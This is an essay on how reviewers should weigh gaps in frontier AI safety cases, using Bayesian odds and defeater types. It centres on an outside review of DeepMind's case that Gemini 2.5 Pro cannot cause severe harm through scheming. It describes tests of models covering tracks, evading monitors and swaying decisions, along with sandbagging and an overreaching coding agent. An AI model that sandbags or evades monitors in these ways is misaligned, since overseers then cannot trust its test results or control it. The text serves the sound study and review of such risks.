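# What a missing or weak argument in an AI safety case says about the system

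## Safety cases and the reviewer's question

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear, rail, aviation and defence industries have written them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer normally writes the case before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and a reviewer checks whether the argument holds.

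A reviewer may find that a safety case lacks an argument it needs, or that an argument is too weak to support its conclusion. The reviewer then has to judge whether this is only a fault in the document or also evidence that the system is dangerous. If only the document is at fault, the developer can rewrite it, but a dangerous system has to be changed or kept out of use.

Here, a system is safe if its risk of the named harm is below the bound its developer claims, and unsafe if the risk is above it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, gives as an example a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a far stricter bound of less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A system that is unsafe in this sense may still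 run for years without harming anyone.

### Where the practice comes from

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. This was part of a move from regulation by detailed rules to an approach in which the regulator sets a goal and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to argue that the plant meets it. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, to the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Most writers cite the definition in a British defence standard, which ties the claim of safety to a specific application in a specific operating environment.

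Safety cases can become paperwork that does little for safety, as the official review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that industries adopt them because they look sensible. Buhl and colleagues add that practitioners mostly consider them effective, which is some evidence, though practitioners are not neutral judges of their own methods. So a safety case that looks complete does not guarantee that the system is safe. The history of the practice does not settle the separate question of whether an incomplete case indicates an unsafe system.

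### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument in between. The claim is what the developer wants the reader to accept. The evidence includes test results, records and expert judgements. The argument explains why the evidence, if sound, supports the claim. Writers usually break the top claim into smaller claims and argue for each one. The developer Anthropic estimates that a full case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages.

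The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published AI template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument joining them. A reader of such a template can see that a model failed certain hacking exercises, but not why this means it would fail at a real attack, with better tools and a determined person guiding it.

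Google DeepMind's published case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro makes a good short example. Its subject is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and its top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm in that way. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.
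- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both branches are true, the top claim follows. DeepMind cites earlier literature and its own threat modelling, which means working out how harm could come about, for the first branch. It offers tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real task, for the second.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found the first branch of this argument poorly supported. Part of the branch rests on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for that premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they judged to be an intuitive analogy. They also gave counterexamples in which people caused severe harm without needing to be stealthy. In July 2024, a faulty update from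 the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released bad code and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of runaway orders.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better example of severe harm than Knight Capital's loss. It cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, while Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they show that someone with privileged access can do great damage without hiding anything, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro had such access or would have misused it.

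### Who writes and who reviews

Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence common to many industries. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. For frontier AI in 2026, most of this happens inside the company.

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only that stage of training, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and left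 out deployment. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may take part in these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a wider requirement that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

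Outside review exists but is small in scale. Barrett's team had six members, who each worked about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but there was little other contact. The team could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. Barrett and colleagues still think outside review is essential, because developers who write their own cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. They describe the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as the closest comparable work.

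### How a risk report differs

A risk report is a developer's account of how much risk its systems pose and why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It sets out the threats considered, the evidence on what the models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic's own experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or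 procedures for such reviews.

A safety case is written to show that the risk is below the bound, whereas a risk report has no predetermined conclusion. Anthropic may find that the risk is high and proceed anyway, arguing that the benefits justify it or that other companies' models would impose much of the same risk regardless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* presents this as useful, since it lets the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptable even while it proceeds.

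A reviewer therefore has to check what the developer set out to show. If a risk report contains no argument that a model's risk is below some bound, the company may never have claimed that it was. Risk reports and safety cases do overlap, however. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" on certain points, such as that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Where a risk report states that the company meets such a standard, a missing or weak argument on that point is a gap, just as it would be in a safety case.

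### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Asking whether a gap is evidence of danger means asking how much, if at all, it should change the probability that the system is dangerous. The standard way to answer uses three terms.

A prior is the probability that someone assigns to a statement before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The prior that matters most here is the baseline risk, the probability that the system is unsafe which the reviewer would assign before reading any safety argument. Odds express the same belief as a comparison: a 20% chance that a system is unsafe leaves an 80% chance that it is safe, so the odds of "unsafe" are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures the force of the evidence. It is the number of times more probable an observation is if the system is unsafe than if it is safe. The rule for combining them is a multiplication:

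odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer initially puts the probability that a system is unsafe at 20%, then finds that its safety case lacks an argument it needs. The reviewer believes this argument would be missing for 60% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds that the system is unsafe therefore double from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 33%.

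Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. The argument is missing for 12 of the unsafe systems and 24 of the safe ones, or 36 in total. A missing argument therefore raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 20% to about 33%, but two out of three systems with the gap are still safe.

The 30% figure for safe systems matters as much as the 60% figure for unsafe ones, even though the reviewer mainly fears unsafe systems. If the argument were also missing for 60% of safe systems, the ratio would be 1, and the gap would not change the reviewer's estimate of how likely the system is to be safe.

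Estimating the inputs is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Two members of Barrett's team tried a related exercise on DeepMind's test results, asking whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. Reviewers can expect much the same when they assess gaps. Writing down both percentages exposes an assumption they might otherwise miss, but the final figure is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it.

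### What a reviewer may conclude from a gap

A reviewer who finds a gap may conclude that the claim is unproven, less probable than before, or false. People shift from one of these conclusions to another without noticing, partly because "the safety case failed" can mean any of them.

A reviewer who calls the claim unproven is judging the support the developer has given, without taking a view about the system. An unproven claim can still be very probably true. Calling the claim less probable reports a change of belief, which may be large or tiny and needs a likelihood ratio above 1 to justify it. Calling it false means that the system's risk exceeds the bound. A gap alone seldom justifies that conclusion, which usually requires direct evidence about the system, such as a test in which the model did the dangerous thing.

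DeepMind's case shows how easily a reader can confuse an unproven premise, a false premise and a false top claim. The paragraph on human oversight is too thin to prove its premise, while the CrowdStrike outage suggests that the premise is false. Writers on safety cases treat these as different kinds of defeater, or reasons to doubt a step in a case. But the premise is about what people can do under oversight, and the top claim is about Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the premise is false, the top claim loses some support but could still be true, because the model might be too weak to do serious damage for reasons that DeepMind never wrote down.

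Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. This assumption works as a burden of proof, a rule on who must show what before a system may be used, rather than as a verdict on the system. A regulator can refuse permission under such a rule while thinking the system is probably safe.

People have two conflicting intuitions about the middle conclusion, that a gap makes safety less probable. One is that a missing argument is not evidence either way. A system's risk doesn't depend on whether anybody has written a good account of it, and plenty of harmless products have never had a safety case. This view has support in AI. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the methods for building safety cases were at an early stage and that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more capable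 systems. Developers may also withhold material for legal, commercial or security reasons. On this view, the reviewer should write "not shown" and leave the probability of safety unchanged.

The opposing intuition is that if the system were safe, its developer would have shown it. The developer built the system, can run any test on it, and employs the people who understand it best. It also has a strong motive to argue convincingly for safety, because it wants permission to proceed. If it still fails to produce a convincing argument, the natural explanation is that it could not, possibly because the system is not safe.

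Each intuition is right about some gaps, and both depend on an assumption about what a developer would have handed over if the system had been safe. Suppose the missing item is a routine test that takes a few days, that the reviewer asked for and that other developers regularly supply. Almost any developer with a safe system would have included it, so its absence should worry the reviewer. But even a developer with a perfectly safe, highly capable model could not demonstrate that it has no hidden aims under any circumstances, so the absence of that demonstration barely changes the probability of danger.

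## Sorting the gaps by what they show

The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case found many faults, most of which don't show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous. Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the case and the tests behind it in 2025, and six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers praise the case's clear structure and its openness about some of its weak points. They also list 20 defeaters they found by checking its logic. DeepMind had already named ten of these, and none of the 20 is a report of Gemini 2.5 Pro doing something dangerous.

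A reviewer with such a list has to separate the entries that concern the model from those that concern only the document.

### Two kinds of defeater

The review team used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) because they had seen existing practice struggle with new kinds of system, such as autonomous machines that rely on machine learning. Each step of the argument should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Evidence has to distinguish a claim from its opposite, not merely fit the claim. The person writing the case also has to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and deal with each one by showing that it fails, changing the system or the case to remove it, or openly accepting it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby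 call a case indefeasible once no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

They define a rebutting defeater as evidence that contradicts a claim, and an undercutting defeater as one that attacks only the support for it. Their example is a test oracle, the means by which engineers judge whether a test came out right. Suppose the evidence that the oracle works is its good performance on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the oracle could have performed just as well whether or not it is sound for the new version. Its past performance is then no evidence that it works now, though it may still be sound.

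*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small drone whose operator claims that the battery has enough charge for the flight. One defeater is "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated", which gives no reason to think that the battery is low. Another of the paper's examples, a wind that drains the battery faster than planned, does give such a reason, so it is a rebutting defeater. Engineers write both kinds as "unless" statements, so even a rebutting defeater starts as only a possibility, and it doesn't count for much until someone checks how strong the wind is.

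Terms vary slightly between papers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines rebutting defeaters as reasons to believe a conclusion is false, and undercutting defeaters as reasons to doubt it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) has a third kind, undermining defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence may be unreliable. These can go with undercutting defeaters here, because unreliable evidence of safety is not evidence of danger.

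Another taxonomy of defeaters, by Gohar and colleagues, has seven categories, one of which covers logical fallacies such as faulty analogy and arguing from ignorance. The taxonomy helps an author who wants to repair a case, but is less useful to a reviewer asking about the system, because people often defend true claims with bad analogies. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, contrasts defeaters with fault trees, which engineers use to trace the events that could lead to a hazard. Defeaters target weaknesses in the argument, so a long list of them is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

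### What the reviewers found

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the case. Elsewhere it had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the threshold to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same abilities under any definition, so the omission is not evidence about the model. But the definition can decide whether the model counts as safe, because a lower threshold includes more events. A reviewer has to settle the definition before judging anything else.

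The top claim had a related problem, because it appeared in three different versions. In DeepMind's diagram, the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", that is, even if it had aims its developers did not intend. The abstract has the softer "almost certainly incapable", and most of the text concerns only harm through scheming. The same evidence can refute one version without refuting another.

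DeepMind also did not describe the system, so its claim might cover only the language model, or also the software that lets it take many steps in a row, its memory and tools, and the people who approve its work. The reviewers listed 11 components in their own description and noted that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The missing description exposes a weakness in the tests, though it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. A model that seems unaware of its circumstances in a short test may learn about them from its instructions, its stored notes or earlier sessions.

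Most of the format errors are clerical. For instance, DeepMind attached evidence directly to claims and left out the statements that should justify each step of the argument. But one error reflected a weakness in the argument itself. DeepMind's argument requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. The guidance that the reviewers followed discourages such "or" arguments, because confidence often requires both halves. The reviewers gave reasons to think that lacking one ability would not be enough here. A stealthy model with no situational awareness might find what it needs to know in its instructions, and an aware model with no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

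The premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm was supported only by an analogy. The reviewers found that the analogy needs three further assumptions: that ordinary oversight has worked well enough on people, that companies will watch AI systems at least as closely, and that AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter to oversight. DeepMind had listed reasons to doubt the second and third, such as the speed at which AI systems act and the economic pressure to supervise them less. The premise about situational awareness also had weak support. DeepMind labelled that support "expert consensus" and cited two works, one of which also discusses ways for AI systems to go wrong without situational awareness. A better writer might have found stronger support for both premises without any change to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

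The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital accidents are evidence that the oversight premise is false, but they involved companies, employees and software updates rather than Gemini. Someone who had never heard of such accidents might reasonably become more worried about any system with privileged access, including Gemini, while someone who already knew about them learns only that DeepMind's premise doesn't fit the facts.

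The reviewers rated the test evidence on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, on which "weak confirmation" still favours the claim. They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The tests should therefore make a reviewer slightly less worried, though they fall well short of proving the claim.

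The ratings were low partly because the tests overlapped. Nine of the 11 situational-awareness tests checked whether the model could notice that it had to edit a configuration file to finish its task. A model might fail these because it uses tools poorly or gives up early. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitoring system. A third, on breaking rules over a long task, was hard to interpret because a model that plans badly would fail it too.

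The remaining two stealth tests come closest to providing evidence of danger. In one of them, a test of decision sabotage, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. The reviewers treat both results as barely informative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another. The first reading seems fairer for the decision test because, as the reviewers point out, a model can be persuasive without being stealthy. Even on the second reading, the results bear only on the stealth half of the argument, not the situational-awareness half.

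DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but took no steps to rule this out. The reviewers classed this as an undercutting defeater. If the model could have been hiding its abilities, its low scores show only the least it can do. This is a reason to distrust the scores, but it isn't evidence that the model hid anything.

Finally, the reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that DeepMind had not covered. In one scenario, a Google engineer gives a coding agent access to the settings of a live service. The agent proposes a change with a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, a colleague approves it, and the new settings later bring down cloud services that airlines and hospitals depend on. In another, staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems. Neither scenario requires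 stealth, situational awareness or a misaligned model, so both could happen even if all of DeepMind's test results were correct.

The reviewers judged, by brainstorming, that the coding accident was moderately plausible without extra protections. They did not know what protections Google had.

### The sorting rule

These findings fall into five kinds. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what would close the gap. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an earlier study with the same lead author, that a developer can eliminate a defeater by changing the safety case, the system or both. If better writing alone would close the gap, the gap cannot have been a fact about the system.

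| Kind of gap | Example from the DeepMind case | What would close it | Direct effect on the estimated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect of presentation | "Severe harm" has no definition | Rewriting | None |
| Absent support | Only an analogy backs the oversight premise | New evidence or analysis | None, but the premise earns no credit |
| Undercutting defeater | The model may have underperformed on purpose | Better tests, or good reason to trust the old ones | Moves the estimate back towards the baseline risk |
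| Rebutting defeater | CrowdStrike, against the oversight premise | Disproving it, changing the system or dropping the claim | Can push the estimate above the baseline risk if it concerns the system |
| Risk left out | An engineer gives a coding agent too much access | An argument that covers the risk | None, and the baseline for that risk stands |

A reviewer should sort findings by their content, regardless of the heading they first appeared under. The "or" argument first appeared as a format error, but the underlying objection is that a model with only one of the two abilities could still do severe harm. The missing system description counts as absent support, and it also led the reviewers to an undercutting defeater about the tests.

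The reviewer also has to check which claim a rebutting defeater rebuts. The CrowdStrike example rebuts a premise, so the top claim loses support but isn't itself rebutted. A rebuttal low in an argument therefore usually affects the top claim in the same way as an undercutting defeater.

Refuting DeepMind's top claim by proving that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm would not be enough to show that the model is unsafe. The claim is about what the model can do, and the reviewers noted that DeepMind said little about what it is inclined to do. The model would be unsafe only if the chance of its causing severe harm were above the bound.

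Risks that a developer leaves out are hard to classify because their classification depends on how the top claim is worded. The coding accident is a possible counterexample to the claim that the system "could not cause severe harm", but it falls outside a claim about scheming. Under either claim, the reviewer's concern should depend on how likely the accident is. A reviewer who learns of a new route to harm may be right to raise a risk estimate that had ignored it, and by the same amount whether they learn of it while reviewing the case or from a textbook. Whether the developer deliberately omitted the risk is a separate question.

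### Why only a rebuttal bears directly on the system

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the kinds of defeater differ. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% probability that a model has top human-level stealth. The reviewer expects a model without that ability to do badly on the stealth tests 90% of the time, and a model with it to do badly 30% of the time. If the model does badly, the odds that it has the ability fall from 1:4 to 1:12, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%.

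The reviewer then realises that a very stealthy model might fail the tests on purpose. If such a model would also do badly 90% of the time, the result is equally probable whether or not the model is very stealthy, so the probability that it is returns to 20%. This doubt cancels the reassurance that the tests gave, but it would raise the probability above 20% only if very stealthy models did badly *more* often than others.

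Suppose instead the model disables a monitor during a test and covers its tracks. The reviewer thinks 50% of models with top human-level stealth would manage this, and 10% of models without it. The odds that the model has such stealth rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or from a probability of 20% to about 56%. This is the only case that leaves the reviewer more worried than at the start.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of evidence that separates the three cases by its sign. If *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence, it is

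(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Here the claim is that the model lacks top human-level stealth. The measure is 0.5 for the original test result, 0 once deliberate failure is just as likely, and about −0.67 for the disabled monitor. An undercutting defeater pulls the measure towards zero, while rebutting evidence has a negative value of its own.

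A reviewer can easily mistake an undercutting defeater for evidence of danger. Someone who read the safety case, believed it and then learned about deliberate underperformance would raise their probability of danger from 8% to 20%. That increase only corrects an earlier mistake, because someone who had never read the case would have been at 20% all along.

Whether a safety case defines its terms depends on who wrote it, how much time they had and what they thought readers needed, whereas a model's behavior in a test depends on the model. Gaps like missing definitions can still be indirect evidence about the system if developers with dangerous systems leave them more often than developers with safe ones. But that inference depends on the developer's abilities and choices, so the reviewer needs to know something about those first.

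The reviewers gave three reasons for not publishing numbers like these for DeepMind's tests. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence, and more precise arithmetic would not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measure stealth at all and whether the results carry over to real use. The third reason matters most for sorting gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise against numbers in most cases and prefer ratings such as low, medium and high, though they find "what if" calculations enlightening.

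### Counter-cases

Assurance 2.0 includes the countercase, a tool for finding rebuttals. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as a safety case for the negation of the top claim, which a separate team might write. It is in one way easier to write than the original safety case, because a single strong defeater is enough. A countercase for Gemini 2.5 Pro would argue that the model *could* cause severe harm.

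The review team wrote three counter-cases with a more modest aim. The first argues that DeepMind's tests cannot establish that the model lacks the two abilities. Part of this objection applies to every AI model, because a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate that by testing behaviour alone. The second argues that DeepMind had no good grounds for relying on human oversight, since people may be unable to keep up with the volume of AI output and tend to trust automated systems too much. The third argues that testing a product is not enough without assurance about the organisation behind it, including how that organisation controls later changes to the model.

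The reviewers state that these three counter-cases "do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur". All three are undercutting defeaters. A reader who heard only that outside experts had built counter-cases against DeepMind could easily mistake them for arguments that severe harm will occur.

Assurance experts recommend that reviewers guard against confirmation bias by trying to prove a system unsafe, and this team did so. It found no strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is dangerous, but this is only slightly reassuring because the team worked by reading, modelling and argument, and the steps it lists include no new tests of the model. The most direct evidence against a claim about what a model can do comes from observing the model, and for that the team had only DeepMind's own results.

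### One developer or the whole field

The reviewers judged that the gaps "reflect the current state of the field" and are not peculiar to DeepMind. If so, most of them would probably have been there whether or not Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. But the reviewers examined only one case, so this is an informed opinion, not a count of how often other developers leave the same gaps. They also applied a strict standard, and Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, helped design the review.

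Some outside evidence supports their view. Like DeepMind's case, the cyberattack template that Feakins and colleagues criticise attaches evidence directly to a claim. The template describes no particular model, so this fault cannot be a symptom of a dangerous one. Feakins and colleagues also find that writers on AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy and neglect developers' earlier choices during design and training. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) report in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for the models they sell, even though customers could build on these cases in their own safety arguments. The paper had to use DeepMind's published case as a stand-in for its example of a fictional robotics company choosing a coding agent.

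DeepMind's purpose in publishing the case also affects how surprising its gaps are. DeepMind cited the case in the official description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the case played some part in the release. But DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, so the reviewers could not settle what the case was for. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, under which DeepMind should have supplied a hazard log (a list of everything that could go wrong, with causes and consequences) and an estimate of the risk remaining after all precautions. Few researchers would include either in a paper about new tests, however safe their model was.

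## Testing whether a missing argument is evidence of danger

A reviewer can test whether any gap is evidence of danger, as with DeepMind's missing hazard log, by asking how often a safe system would have come with the missing material and how often an unsafe one would.

### Why a gap has to count for something

Most people accept that a strong argument for safety should make a reader less worried. It follows that the lack of one should make the reader more worried, if only slightly. Before opening the safety case, the reviewer knows that it will either contain a strong argument on some point or have a gap there. Let D mean that the system is unsafe, S that the case has the strong argument, and G that it has the gap. Then

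P(D) = P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | G) × P(G)

P(D) is the baseline risk. P(D | S) is the reviewer's estimate of danger after finding a strong argument, and P(D | G) is the estimate after finding a gap. The baseline is a weighted average of these two estimates, so it lies between them. If a strong argument would lower the estimate below the baseline, a gap must raise it above the baseline.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the same proof in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. The proof conflicts with the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" and with a long tradition in logic. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) point out that logicians since John Locke have treated the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. A typical textbook example of the fallacy is the argument that ghosts must exist because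 nobody has proved that they don't.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, attribute this weakness to the examples' content, not their form. "Nobody has found a hidden trigger in this model" has the same form as the argument about ghosts. It is weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger after an afternoon's search, but much stronger evidence after six months' work by a team that has found hidden triggers in other models.

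The result depends on the strong argument being a real sign of safety. If a developer could produce an equally impressive argument for any system, neither its presence should reassure the reviewer nor its absence worry them. The reviewer also knows only that the argument is missing from the safety case, not that no such argument exists, so the probabilities have to allow for developers who have a good argument and leave it out.

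### How much a gap counts

Take a baseline risk of 30%, and an argument that would appear in strong form with probability 0.6 if the system is safe and 0.1 if it is unsafe. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. Among 100 such systems, the reviewer would expect the following:

| | Strong argument | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Unsafe systems | 3 | 27 | 30 |
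| All systems | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Share that are unsafe | about 7% | about 49% | 30% |

The gap has a probability of 0.9 if the system is unsafe and 0.4 if it is safe, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25. This raises the odds of danger from 3:7 to 6.75:7, or the probability from 30% to about 49%. A strong argument would have lowered the probability to about 7%. The chance of a strong argument was 45% and the chance of a gap was 55%, so the two results average to the original 30% (0.45 × 6.7% + 0.55 × 49.1%).

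Some arguments are too difficult for almost anyone to make, such as a demonstration that a highly capable model has no hidden aims. Suppose this demonstration would appear in the safety case with probability 0.05 if the system is safe and 0.01 if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio for its absence is then 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the probability of danger from 30% to only 31%.

A strong argument of this second kind would still be very reassuring. It is five times as probable for a safe system as for an unsafe one, so finding it would lower the estimate from 30% to about 8%, almost as far as in the first example. A reviewer can't judge how worrying an absence is by imagining how comforting the argument would have been. The two are related by

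rise after a gap = fall after a strong argument × P(S) / P(G)

In the first example, the fall is 23.3 percentage points, and multiplying it by 0.45 / 0.55 gives a rise of 19.1 points. In the second, the fall is 22.1 points, but the multiplier is only 0.038 / 0.962, so the rise is less than one point.

The likelihood ratio of a gap also has a ceiling. Its denominator is the false-alarm rate, the probability that a safe system has the gap, and its numerator can never exceed 1. Even if no unsafe system ever came with the argument, the ratio could be no higher than 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. From a baseline of 30%, this gives the following limits:

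| Safe systems with the argument | False-alarm rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1.05 | 31% |
| 30% | 70% | 1.4 | 38% |
| 60% | 40% | 2.5 | 52% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 99% | 1% | 100 | 98% |

A missing argument can therefore be strong evidence of danger only if the share of safe systems that would have had it is close to 100%. The lower rows also show how sensitive the result is to this share. A reviewer who thinks 99% of safe systems would have the argument, when the true figure is 90%, may overstate the strength of the evidence tenfold.

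Yudkowsky uses gaps in the fossil record as an example of weak evidence from absence. Fossils rarely form, so a missing intermediate form is only weak evidence against common descent, especially when many other fossils support it. He adds that having no positive observations at all would be cause for worry. Likewise, a safety case that lacks one hard argument but has several good ones is much stronger than a case with none.

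A reviewer usually knows more than the fact that an argument is missing, and should use the most specific description available. In the first example, suppose that some developers leave the space blank, while others write that a test is under way and give a date for the results. If such a note appears for 20% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, it leaves the estimate at 30%. The other missing arguments are blank spaces, which appear for 20% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe ones, so a blank space has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises the estimate to 60%. The figure of 49% is correct only for a reviewer who knows that the argument is missing but not whether the developer left a note.

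### Why the reviewer cannot have it both ways

The two estimates in the worked example have to average to the original 30%, because otherwise the reviewer would expect to change their mind in a known direction. A reviewer who is confident that reading a safety case will make them more worried should already be more worried. Yudkowsky calls this rule conservation of expected evidence, and the LessWrong entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* also gives its older name, the law of total expectation.

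The rule explains why an expected gap has so little effect. In the second example, the reviewer was 96% sure of finding a gap before opening the document, so finding it raised the estimate of danger only slightly. A strong argument would have lowered the estimate a lot, but it was so unlikely that this small rise was enough to balance the possible drop.

Yudkowsky uses a congressional hearing of February 1942 to illustrate the mistake of treating both an observation and its absence as evidence for the same claim. Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, was testifying about Japanese Americans when a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting to strike together. The absence of sabotage was actually evidence against a plot, because a secret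 organisation might wait, but people with no such organisation are even less likely to commit sabotage. If the absence of sabotage had been evidence for a plot, an act of sabotage would have been evidence against one, which it is hard to imagine Warren accepting.

Some readers of the essay defended Warren by adding a third possibility, that scattered sympathisers commit small acts of sabotage without organisation. A complete absence of sabotage would count against that possibility, and it could make a disciplined plot more probable if Warren had already nearly ruled out that everyone was harmless. This reasoning is valid, but anyone who uses it also has to treat small, uncoordinated acts of sabotage as evidence against a plot.

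Reviewers of safety cases can make Warren's mistake too. A suspicious reviewer may read a thin argument as a sign that the developer is hiding something, and a thorough one as a sign that the developer has worked hard to hide it. A thin argument and a thorough one can't both raise the estimate of danger. The reviewer can guard against the mistake by writing down, before opening the safety case, how a strong argument on each point would change the estimate. If a strong argument on some point wouldn't change it, a gap there shouldn't either.

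### When an argument the reviewer believed turns out to be flawed

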